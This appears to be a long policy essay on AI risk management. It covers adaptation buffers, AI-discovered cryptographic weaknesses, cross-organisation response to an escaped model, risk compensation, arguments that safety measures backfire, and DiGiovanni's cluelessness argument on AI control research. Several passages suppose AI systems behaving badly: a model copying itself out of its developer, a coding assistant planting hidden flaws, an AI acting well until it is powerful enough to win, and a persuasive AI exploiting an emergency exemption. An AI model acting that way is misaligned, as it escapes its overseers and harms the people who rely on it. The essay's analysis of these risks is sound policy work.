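An adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, so it depends on a forecast more than a speed limit does. The forecast is fairly easy, because the most advanced models already show what cheaper ones will soon do. Some preparations also help against dangers nobody has foreseen. For example, people can develop a drug that works against many viruses without guessing which one an attacker will choose.

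Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of dangerous abilities and by forecasting them earlier. She doubts the buffer would be long enough if AI progress were very fast. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people already have more dangerous. By 2026 the buffer may have been much shorter than two years, since Lifland and colleagues put Chinese developers, some of whom publish their models' weights, only four to eight months behind American ones. A water company that needs 18 months to replace its control software could finish within a two-year buffer but not within an eight-month one. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape control.

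### Replacing the internet's weakened cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and were there from the start, so the faulty methods were already in wide use. The number of people who know how to attack them can still grow. The companies are trying to slow that growth by withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and by strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with such attacks. They also now plan to finish switching their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 instead of in several years.

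Repair makes up a large part of T here, whereas in Philadelphia most of T was detection. Even two leading AI companies that know the weaknesses may need almost seven months from the announcement to complete the repair, although the replacement standards already exist. A regional hospital will probably need longer. Outsiders cannot calculate all of T because the companies have not published the dates of their discoveries.

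Secrecy slows an attack only until someone else discovers it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could well do the same, and according to the statement, American labs are not the only ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to fix first. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as advising organisations to assume that anything using either of two very common encryption methods could be at risk, so some may replace systems that were never in danger.

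The repair would take far longer if it had not already begun. According to Ma, governments and businesses had been working on the new standards for years because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones. That work turned out to help against codebreaking by AI as well. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green had said that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch was already under way (quoted in Willison, 2026).

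This was partly luck, since the weaknesses could have been in the mathematics behind the new standards, as they are in some newer schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. The growth factor multiplies the reach a faulty system already has, so it has no effect on a fault that researchers find before anyone relies on the system.

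The US National Security Agency wants operators of sensitive systems to build "crypto-agility", as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. This means engineers can replace a system's encryption method without rebuilding everything around it. They can then repair the system faster whichever method fails and whoever breaks it, so they don't have to predict the next failure. But they need another secure method to switch to.

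### Who acts when prevention fails

Somebody also has to respond once a fault is found. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A developer can shorten the response part of T by keeping people on call who have the authority to shut a system down. But many incidents involve several organisations, and a developer's staff cannot make decisions for a cloud provider or a power company.

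*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* examines the voluntary safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and compares them with arrangements for nuclear accidents, pandemics and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies set out when a developer must tighten its own safeguards, but contain little on how it would work with others after those safeguards fail. They include no plan, for instance, for a model that copies itself out of the company but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is. Without agreed plans, the organisations involved might not seriously discuss how to respond together until the emergency has begun.

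The paper recommends a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for plans that don't fit together. Suppose a cloud provider promises to shut down an escaped model within an hour of hearing from its developer, while the developer's plan allows two days to confirm an escape before telling anyone. The authority would find this delay before a real escape. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a bond.

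Nobody has tried the registry for AI, so there is no evidence of how much time it would save. Its scenarios would also be another incomplete list. Still, much of what the organisations agreed for one emergency, such as whom to call and who may order a shutdown, would apply to another, though a technical repair would carry over less well.

Companies have little incentive to pay for these measures. The paper points out that standby capacity benefits many people, while its cost falls on whoever maintains it. Companies may also prefer vague plans because they leave more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The paper considers prevention the better investment against existential risks and does not propose taking money from it. It argues for these measures because even prevention that works 99 percent of the time will sometimes fail.

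### What slack costs

Slower rollout and faster repair may protect users equally well, but slower rollout also delays the system's benefits. Suppose a medical AI system starts with 1 percent of the patients it could help. It reaches all of them in about 200 days if its reach doubles every 30 days, and in about 400 if its reach doubles every 60. If full use would save ten lives a day, and partial use proportionately fewer, nearly 1,600 more people die under the slower rollout when the system has no fault. Faster repair mainly adds the wages of people who spend much of their time waiting for a fault to appear. A developer should therefore shorten T as far as it can before it slows the rollout of a useful system.

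A company that slows down alone also loses ground. Suppose two companies start with equal numbers of users, and one doubles its users every 60 days while its less careful rival doubles every 30. After 120 days, the first has grown fourfold and the rival sixteenfold, so the careful company's share has fallen from a half to a fifth, and most customers are using the system with less slack. Real companies are under considerable pressure to grow. When OpenAI announced its limits on Astra, it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had a strong reason to show investors fast growth.

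Growth can also use up slack that a developer already has. If the doubling time T and the repair time d are both 60 days, reach doubles during a repair. If demand then speeds up so that T falls to 15 days, reach grows 16-fold during the same repair. Managers may also use up the slack themselves. If engineers halve the repair time and the sales team responds by rolling out twice as fast, users are no better protected against a fault that harms each of them once.

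A regulator could try to prevent this by forbidding developers to double a system's reach in less time than their slowest recent repair took. A developer that took 81 days to deal with an error could then double its system's reach at most once every 81 days. The developer would gain by finding and fixing faults quickly, but also by leaving old faults undiscovered, since a search like the one that turned up the January break-in would add a seven-month delay to its record. The rule would therefore work only if someone independent searched for faults.

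### When spare time does not help

Some faults have no visible effect until the damage is complete. Suppose an AI coding assistant puts a hidden flaw into the software it writes, and the flaw does nothing for 500 days. By then the assistant will have reached all its potential users, whether the rollout takes 200 days or 400. A slower rollout would help only if it lasted longer than the flaw stayed hidden, or if somebody used the time to inspect the code. An AI system that behaved well until it had enough reach to do serious harm would present the same problem, because a slower rollout would only delay the harm.

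Repair can also come too late for harm that is already under way. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If they learn to break the encryption in 2028, they can read messages they recorded in 2026, even if the sender switched to a safer method in 2027. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure. For that equipment, T is the time the owner takes to replace it.

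Finally, spare time helps only if organisations use it. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A hospital may be ready for the attacks if it spends those months replacing its oldest software, but waiting for more details will leave it as vulnerable as if it had had no warning.

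## How safety measures can make things worse

If a regulator slows the rollout of a faultless medical AI system, patients die who would otherwise have lived. A critic can describe a scenario like this for any measure that changes which AI systems people build or when they build them.

### A bad scenario for every measure

The critic first looks for something the measure prevents or delays, such as a model that a rule holds back for three months. The critic then describes a disaster that only this model could avert. For example, a pandemic begins in the first month, and the model would have designed a vaccine in the second. The same method works against measures that speed things up. If a government pays for more safety research, the critic imagines a terrorist using a discovery that would otherwise have come ten years later. Doing nothing turns out better than the measure in each case, so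 no measure with real effects can dominate doing nothing by being better in every scenario.

Like safety measures, almost nothing else can be guaranteed to leave people better off whatever happens. A household that gets the same electricity at a lower price might spend the savings on a motorcycle and crash it. It seemed better off in every scenario only because the scenarios covered different winters and left out how it might spend the savings. The critic can also invent scenarios that count against doing nothing, such as one in which the three-month delay stops a terrorist from using the model to start the pandemic. Choosing the option with the less harmful worst case doesn't help, because the critic can always invent a worse one for either side.

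Describing a scenario shows that it is possible, but a government also needs to know how likely it is. Suppose a delay loses 10 units of benefit and removes a 5 percent chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm. If q is the probability of an equally harmful disaster that only the delayed model could avert, the expected gain from the delay is 50 − 10 − 1,000q. This is positive when q is below 4 percent, so someone who puts q at 0.1 percent should support the delay.

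The weaker claims about robustness can therefore still be true. To refute the claim that the delay is better under every reasonable probability distribution, the critic must argue that an estimate above 4 percent is reasonable. One bad scenario doesn't refute the claim that the delay is acceptable in most scenarios, and it doesn't affect a ceiling on one kind of loss, such as the online shop's £2,000 limit on daily refunds.

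### When a pause prolongs the danger

Safety measures can do harm in some fairly likely scenarios. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower development adds state risk because developers spend more months at each level, but it also gives safety research more time.

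Suppose existing systems carry a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each month, and the step to the next generation carries a 4 percent chance. A one-year pause adds about a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe from existing systems. If safety research during that year halves the risk of the step, it removes only 2 percentage points, so the pause increases the total risk. If the monthly chance is instead 0.1 percent, the pause adds only about 1.2 percentage points and reduces the total risk.

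This example assumes that the monthly danger ends when the next generation arrives. The paper makes a similar assumption about the end of development. One reason is that an AI that outperforms top experts, and is still under control, can help align its successors. If the next generation were just as dangerous from month to month, developers would face that danger with or without the pause. Safety research also reduces state risk, a benefit that the paper includes but the example leaves out.

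In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) model, systems that are already too capable for existing safety knowledge keep creating risk during a pause in AI development until that knowledge catches up. A government that pauses development should therefore also restrict what the most dangerous existing systems can access.

### The climber who is certain to fall

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make the more sweeping argument that, under certain assumptions, we should expect safety measures to do more harm than good.

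They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

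2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.

3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt the safety measure than if they don't.

4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the measure. Only the failure has to be certain. The premises about power and damage concern what we expect on average, so a particular failure could still do little damage. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead surgeons to develop ever more dangerous instruments.

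Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimists' denial that failure is certain. They argue that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a later disaster will involve a more powerful AI. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety mechanism relies on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfect control is harder than the last. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

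Others accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nets can fail too, that nobody can undo deaths, and that some of these precautions would also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because even though they would help the climber get higher, they would also let her slow her fall.

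A third group considers what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure AI disasters will follow a fixed sequence like this, and they accept that such cases need careful weighing. They also have no decisive argument against someone who thinks one sufficiently bad failure would end dangerous AI development for good.

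### If failure is avoidable or damage has a ceiling

Suppose that without a certain safety measure, an AI system fails when it can do 20 units of damage. With the measure, it either fails later, when it can do 100, or never fails.

| Assumptions | Expected damage without the measure | Expected damage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is certain | 20 | 100 |
| The measure has a 50% chance of preventing failure for good | 20 | 50 |
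| The measure has a 90% chance of preventing failure for good | 20 | 10 |
| Failure is certain, but damage cannot exceed 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Damage cannot exceed 20, and the measure has a 50% chance of preventing failure for good | 20 | 10 |

When damage grows with power, the measure is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of permanently preventing failure. The argument therefore still has some force when failure is likely but not certain. The measure is worthwhile with any chance of preventing failure if damage is capped at 20.

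A constant 1 percent yearly chance of failure adds up to about 63 percent over a century and near certainty over a thousand years. But if safety work cuts that chance by a tenth each year, the chance of ever failing stays below 10 percent. The disagreement over whether failure is inevitable is partly about whether the yearly chance can keep falling. If human error keeps it above some fixed level, failure is certain eventually, although it could take many centuries.

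Forum comments on Cappelen and colleagues' paper have also questioned its premises. One reader asked whether the paper assumes its conclusion. Another objected that its argument doesn't apply to pausing AI development, a central demand of some safety advocates, because a pause doesn't make AI more powerful by the time it first fails. A third pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align their systems. If they would build equally powerful AI without safety measures, withholding those measures achieves nothing.

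Svarc argues that a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025), fails to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they were only giving reasons to lower the estimated chance of alignment succeeding. They add that states are often at peace because they can deter each other, while people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it doesn't show that failure is certain, which the climber argument requires.

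Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne acknowledge that their argument stops applying once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her. They are not sure AI has a maximum loss like this, since it might do something worse than kill everyone. But an access limit that holds, like the shop's cap on refunds, sets a maximum for one kind of loss however capable the system becomes. The climber argument therefore counts most against measures that make AI systems reliable enough for developers to keep expanding them, such as testing, and least against access limits and pauses.

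### Taking more risk because it seems safer

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. The idea became well known through a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, reports that later work proved Peltzman's results wrong.

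The evidence since then is mixed. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory test, even though it could not protect them there. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of research on real cycling, finds that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any effect of riskier riding.

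A leverage limit gives banks a reason to buy riskier assets, but British banks seem not to have done so. A study quoted in Finadium's *Bank of England working paper* found that banks subject to the British leverage ratio did not increase the risk of their assets compared with other banks, and slightly reduced their leverage.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by James Hedlund, which concluded that risk compensation depends on four things: how visible the safety measure is, how much people think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. AI developers seem likely to score highly on all four. They know which safeguards they have and usually believe in them, they gain from releasing more powerful systems, and they decide what to release.

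Suppose a company can release a cautious system that earns 10 units and has a 2 percent chance of disaster, or an ambitious one that earns 15 and has an 8 percent chance. The company values each system at its earnings minus 1 unit for each percentage point of risk. The cautious system is worth 8 and the ambitious one 7, so it releases the cautious one. A safety breakthrough then halves both risks. The cautious system is now worth 9 and the ambitious one 11, so the company switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 4 percent.

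A larger breakthrough that cut both risks by 90 percent would have helped. The company would still have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen to 0.8 percent. The smaller breakthrough would also have helped if a reckless company had released the ambitious system from the start, because the chance of disaster would have dropped from 8 to 4 percent. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* draws a similar conclusion from a model of competing developers. Safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already building the most powerful systems they can.

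*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise finds that risk compensation can reduce or reverse the benefit of a safety improvement when competing states are not already using the riskiest technology. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions. More plausibly, competition cancels some or all of the benefit. A regulator could prevent this by capping the total risk. With a cap of 2 percent, the company in the example could not release the ambitious system after the smaller breakthrough, and would release the cautious one with a risk of 1 percent.

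A weak rule can also reduce safety by making one company rely on another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, and shows that this can happen when a weak safety standard applies only to the specialist. For example, without any rule the developer might contribute 6 units of safety and the specialist 3, for a total of 9. If a new rule requires the specialist's product to reach 8, the developer might contribute only 2, knowing that the specialist has to supply the other 6, so the total drops to 8. In the model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem and improve safety and performance.

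### Safety research that speeds up AI, and accidents that never happen

Some safety techniques also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers use it to make models behave as people intend, but Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. That success attracts investment, which pays for more powerful systems. The size of this effect is unclear, because companies would have had a strong commercial reason to develop such techniques anyway. Funders could reduce the problem by favouring work that does little to improve products, such as tests for hidden flaws.

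Preventing small accidents may also make people complacent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that accidents can build support for a ban on dangerous AI research, so preventing them makes a ban less likely. Small accidents sometimes lead to stricter rules, as when Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that people should count on accidents. It may be wrong to let people be seriously harmed for a goal that might never be achieved. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might cause none until it is powerful enough to win. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to prepare so that, if an accident happens, they can use it to change policy. Companies could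 also publish every serious failure they catch in testing, which would warn the public without anyone getting hurt.

### More power for licensed firms and the state

Safety rules can concentrate power because their costs are often fixed. A £20 million audit costs 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion, but 40 percent for one with £50 million. If only three developers can afford a licence, they gain influence over the government that regulates them, and a flaw in one of their models affects far more users.

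Having more developers isn't always safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare a world with one superintelligent AI to a world with many. If any such AI has a 20 percent chance of being aligned, people have a 20 percent chance of surviving in the world with one. In the world with many, about a fifth of the AIs are aligned, and if all the AIs bargain peacefully, people survive with about a fifth of the resources. If the AIs fight, people may do much worse than with one AI.

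Rules that hold back some developers can also make them more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent, and were more likely to do so when they were behind. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable hostile state that is slightly behind may also cut corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

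The state can gain too much power as well. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) reposts an argument by the writer Casey Mock that a conflict like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic was bound to happen, because the AI safety community had spent years describing AI as catastrophically dangerous. This is one writer's interpretation of one dispute, but the reasoning is plausible. Officials who believe a technology could decide a war have a strong reason to control it, and a licensing law would give them a way. To reduce this risk, courts could review licensing decisions, and the law could forbid officials to use safety powers for military or political purposes.

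### Nearly getting an AI's goals right

An AI that cares nothing about people might kill them because they are in its way, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and suffering. An AI with almost the right goals might have such a reason. Safety research could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely, even as it makes good ones more likely.

In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward used to train a version of its GPT-2 language model. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that OpenAI had told human raters to score lowest, and nobody noticed until training had finished. The error did little harm, but it shows how a small mistake can push a system towards what its designers most wanted to avoid.

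Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction −100 and a future of mass suffering −1,000. Without safety research, the chance of a good future is 40 percent and the chance of extinction is 60 percent, for an expected value of −20. Research raises the chance of a good future to 60 percent but adds a chance x of mass suffering, leaving 40 percent minus x for extinction. The expected value is then 20 − 900x, so the research is worthwhile if x is below about 4.4 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of x, and someone who thinks mass suffering is far worse than −1,000 would set a much lower limit. Developers can reduce x by checking for reversed rewards before training and stopping automatically if a model's behaviour moves sharply in the wrong direction.

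### The worst scenario for each kind of measure

Many of these harms come from a measure's design, so changing the design can reduce them, but the changes can also cause harm. For example, an emergency exemption would let a government use a restricted model against a pandemic, but an impatient minister or a persuasive AI system could exploit it to get around the cap. Abuse would be harder if two independent bodies had to approve the exemption and it ended automatically after 30 days.

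| Kind of measure | Scenario in which it does most harm | Change that reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on exposure | A disaster begins that the restricted system could have averted, or the work moves to a more reckless developer | A short emergency exemption for one named use, and agreements that cover rival developers |
| Buffers | A company games the tests, treats a pass as proof of safety and gives a dangerous system far more reach | A limit on reach that stays in place after a pass, and surprise tests by outsiders |
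| Reversibility | Managers release a dangerous system because they believe they can withdraw it, but it does permanent damage within hours | A ban on irreversible actions without human approval, and regular shutdown drills |
| Slack | A useful system arrives too late to save lives, while dangerous older systems stay in use | Faster release for low-risk uses, and tighter access limits on older systems during the delay |

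## The argument from considerations nobody has thought of

A developer can redesign a measure to avoid a harm only after somebody has thought of the harm. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the effects nobody has thought of are so important, and so hard to weigh, that impartial altruists have no grounds for calling any AI safety measure better than inaction. Impartial altruists want to do as much good as possible for everyone their actions affect, including people born a million years from now and any minds on other planets.

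He calls the problem unawareness. People have not thought of some possibilities at all, and have only a vague idea of many others. "A misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both futures in which the AI leaves humans nothing and futures in which it leaves them 1 percent of the space it can reach.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three claims.

1. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, a person needs more than a feeling that it is sensible. They must expect that an ideal version of themselves, who could add up every possible consequence, would rank it higher.

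2. If a person's idea of the consequences is vague enough, they have no basis for expecting the ideal version to rank either action higher, or to rank the two equally.

3. Everyone's idea of the total consequences of any action is that vague.

If all three are true, impartial altruism cannot guide anyone's choices, and it supports inaction no more than action. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

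### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

A safety measure usually aims to change one thing, such as the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humans. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni uses a framework from Anni Leskelä to separate two requirements. A measure has outcome robustness if the intended change would make things better overall. It has implementation robustness if it brings about that change without side effects that might outweigh the benefit.

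Suppose a town builds a wall to prevent floods. The plan lacks outcome robustness if the town's farms depend on the mud that floods leave behind. It lacks implementation robustness if the wall might collapse or send the water into a hospital downstream.

DiGiovanni doubts that preventing an AI takeover meets even the first requirement, though it seems to do so easily. Humans who settled other planets might treat other minds cruelly, or might lock in their own values without much thought. He considers it unclear whether the universe would be better off with them than with misaligned AI. Safety research might also fail the second requirement, for more familiar reasons. It might make AI companies complacent and so make a takeover more likely, or it might reduce the danger of a takeover but contribute to a war between great powers with new weapons.

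### Comparing measures under many sets of probabilities

People who don't trust any single probability can use a range. In an example from *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. DiGiovanni uses ranges for the value of outcomes as well as their probabilities.

A person using his method lists the futures they can think of, plus a catch-all for everything else. They imagine more specific versions of each future, give each version a value, and weight the versions in every way that seems reasonable. Suppose an AI takeover is worth 0 if the AI turns everything into paperclips and 0.5 if it leaves humans 1 percent of the space it can reach. If reasonable weights run from 80:20 to 20:80, a takeover is worth between 0.1 and 0.4. The person then calculates the expected value of each action under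 every reasonable set of weights.

By the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it does better on every sensible estimate of the probabilities, as wearing a seat belt does. Mogensen (2019) argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that many priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, are hard to reconcile with this rule.

If neither action is better under every set, they are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. A small bonus would settle a choice between two equally good jobs. But if the expected value of a measure, compared with inaction, ranges from −1,000 to +1,200, evidence that adds 5 units only shifts the range to −995 to +1,205. The range still includes both negative and positive values, so weak evidence in favour of the measure cannot settle the choice.

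### A calculation with invented numbers

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are wrong. He considers four futures. In the first three, the values of rogue AI, benevolent humans and malevolent humans, respectively, become permanent and spread through space, and the fourth is the catch-all. The table gives his ranges for what each future is worth and how the research changes its probability.

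| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the research is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. In a favourable case, the research cuts the probability of a rogue AI future by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, in the order of the table:

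net effect = (−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

In an unfavourable case, everything is the same except that the benevolent future is worth only 0.2:

net effect = (−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 0.2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = −0.0122

The research prevents the same number of takeovers in both cases, so the difference is a failure of outcome robustness. For the research to break even, the benevolent future would have to be worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one, because nearly half the probability it takes from rogue AI goes to futures worth nothing.

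Other cases show failures of implementation. In one pair, the net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045 when the research raises the probability of a rogue AI future by half a point instead of lowering it. In another pair, the research lowers that probability by 0.2 points in both cases. The net effect is +0.0010 if all 0.2 points go to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if only a fifth do and the rest go to other futures that are slightly bad.

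DiGiovanni calls these numbers "wild guesses" and says that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The calculation therefore shows what follows from wide ranges, but not that they should be this wide. He also assumes, for simplicity, that any value in one range can be combined with any value in another. If whatever made the human future poor would also make the AI future poor, the unfavourable combination of 0.7 and 0.2 might not be reasonable.

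### Six ways out that DiGiovanni rejects

One way to avoid the conclusion is to assume that a measure's unknown effects cancel out on average, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems and then realises that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. That discovery is some evidence about what else the campaigner has missed, and there is no reason to expect the arguments for more pessimism and for more optimism to balance exactly. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that people should then correct their estimates in the direction of the evidence. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests several directions and the overall correction is unclear.

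Others would extrapolate from the known considerations, as a pollster does from a sample, but people don't discover considerations at random. They may think mostly of the ones that fit their eagerness to act or their caution, and what they read and whom they talk to also matters. The overall bias might favour safety measures or count against them, and not knowing its direction doesn't justify assuming it is zero.

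A third suggestion is to copy strategies that succeeded in the past. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who could have done well by promoting peace, good institutions and philosophical reflection without foreseeing the next two centuries. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. But human biology and economics largely determined what happened to people in that time, and may matter much less across the universe. The altruist's success also depends on whether animals count morally, because people in a stable and prosperous world went on to build factory farms.

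Simple heuristics might be safer than detailed predictions, because an argument with many steps can go wrong in many places. DiGiovanni answers that we can't assume complicated effects cancel out or matter little in total. Suppose a measure has a 90 percent chance of a direct benefit of 10 units, so its expected direct benefit is 9. Suppose it also has 200 possible indirect effects, each 10 percent likely and worth either plus or minus 10 units. If 95 of these are good and 105 are bad, their combined expected value is −10, which outweighs the direct benefit.

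Events that will soon fix the course of history, such as a permanent AI takeover, might be easier to judge. DiGiovanni considers this focus on lock-in one of the better proposals, but thinks people still have too vague an idea of the possible outcomes and of their own influence on them. Suppose a measure moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans, and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is 0.05 units better than the rogue one, and the malevolent future is 1 unit worse, the measure gains 0.005 units in expectation and loses 0.01.

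Finally, altruists could build capacity by saving money, doing research or recruiting allies, and leave the hard choices to better-informed successors. This resembles the case for waiting to learn. But recruiting allies or gaining political influence could speed up an AI race. Even saving money has side effects, since the money might otherwise have paid for something urgent and valuable. An impartial altruist would have to weigh these effects too before approving of saving.

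### How wide the ranges should be

Some defenders of work on the distant future accept ranges of probabilities but think reasonable ranges are much narrower. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, say that on every reasonable estimate, work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000.

With narrower ranges, AI control research could be better than inaction under every distribution. Suppose the research is certain to move between 0.5 and 1 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and has no other effect, and that the rogue future is worth at most 0.5 and the benevolent one at least 0.8. The research then gains at least 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015. All these numbers lie within DiGiovanni's ranges, and the dispute is about whether people can justify ruling out the rest of those ranges.

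DiGiovanni thinks Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how often measures could backfire. He bases this on the biased way people discover considerations and on how vaguely they picture the futures they do consider, not on the mere possibility of harm. Both are good reasons for wider ranges, but they don't establish how much wider, and his conclusion needs ranges wide enough to include net harm.

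Greaves and MacAskill also argue that unawareness is no more of a problem for rational choice than ordinary uncertainty. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. That person would probably have overlooked the benefits of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. The choice was bad in hindsight, but it could still have been rational given what the person knew. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least describe the outcomes they are comparing. If they can't, expected value isn't well defined. The same difficulty prevents a risk analyst from estimating losses from a catastrophe that nobody has described.

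### Choosing when no measure wins everywhere

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but did not change their minds significantly, and did not award an extra prize of up to $50,000.

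Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the maximality rule with an example in which a group of people faces a lifetime of torture. If you do nothing, all of it will happen. If you act, the expected result is somewhere between preventing all of it and adding a nanosecond. Under the maximality rule, neither choice is better, because one extreme estimate favours inaction by a nanosecond. Yet slight new evidence that removed that estimate would make acting clearly better.

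Vinding would let people prefer one option over another to some degree. One simple version takes the range of values each option might have, finds the difference between the two midpoints, and divides it by the sum of the half-widths. If a cap on AI is worth between −20 and 100 and having no cap is worth between −30 and 30, the midpoints are 40 and 0 and the half-widths are 60 and 30. The cap is then better to degree 40/90, or about 0.44.

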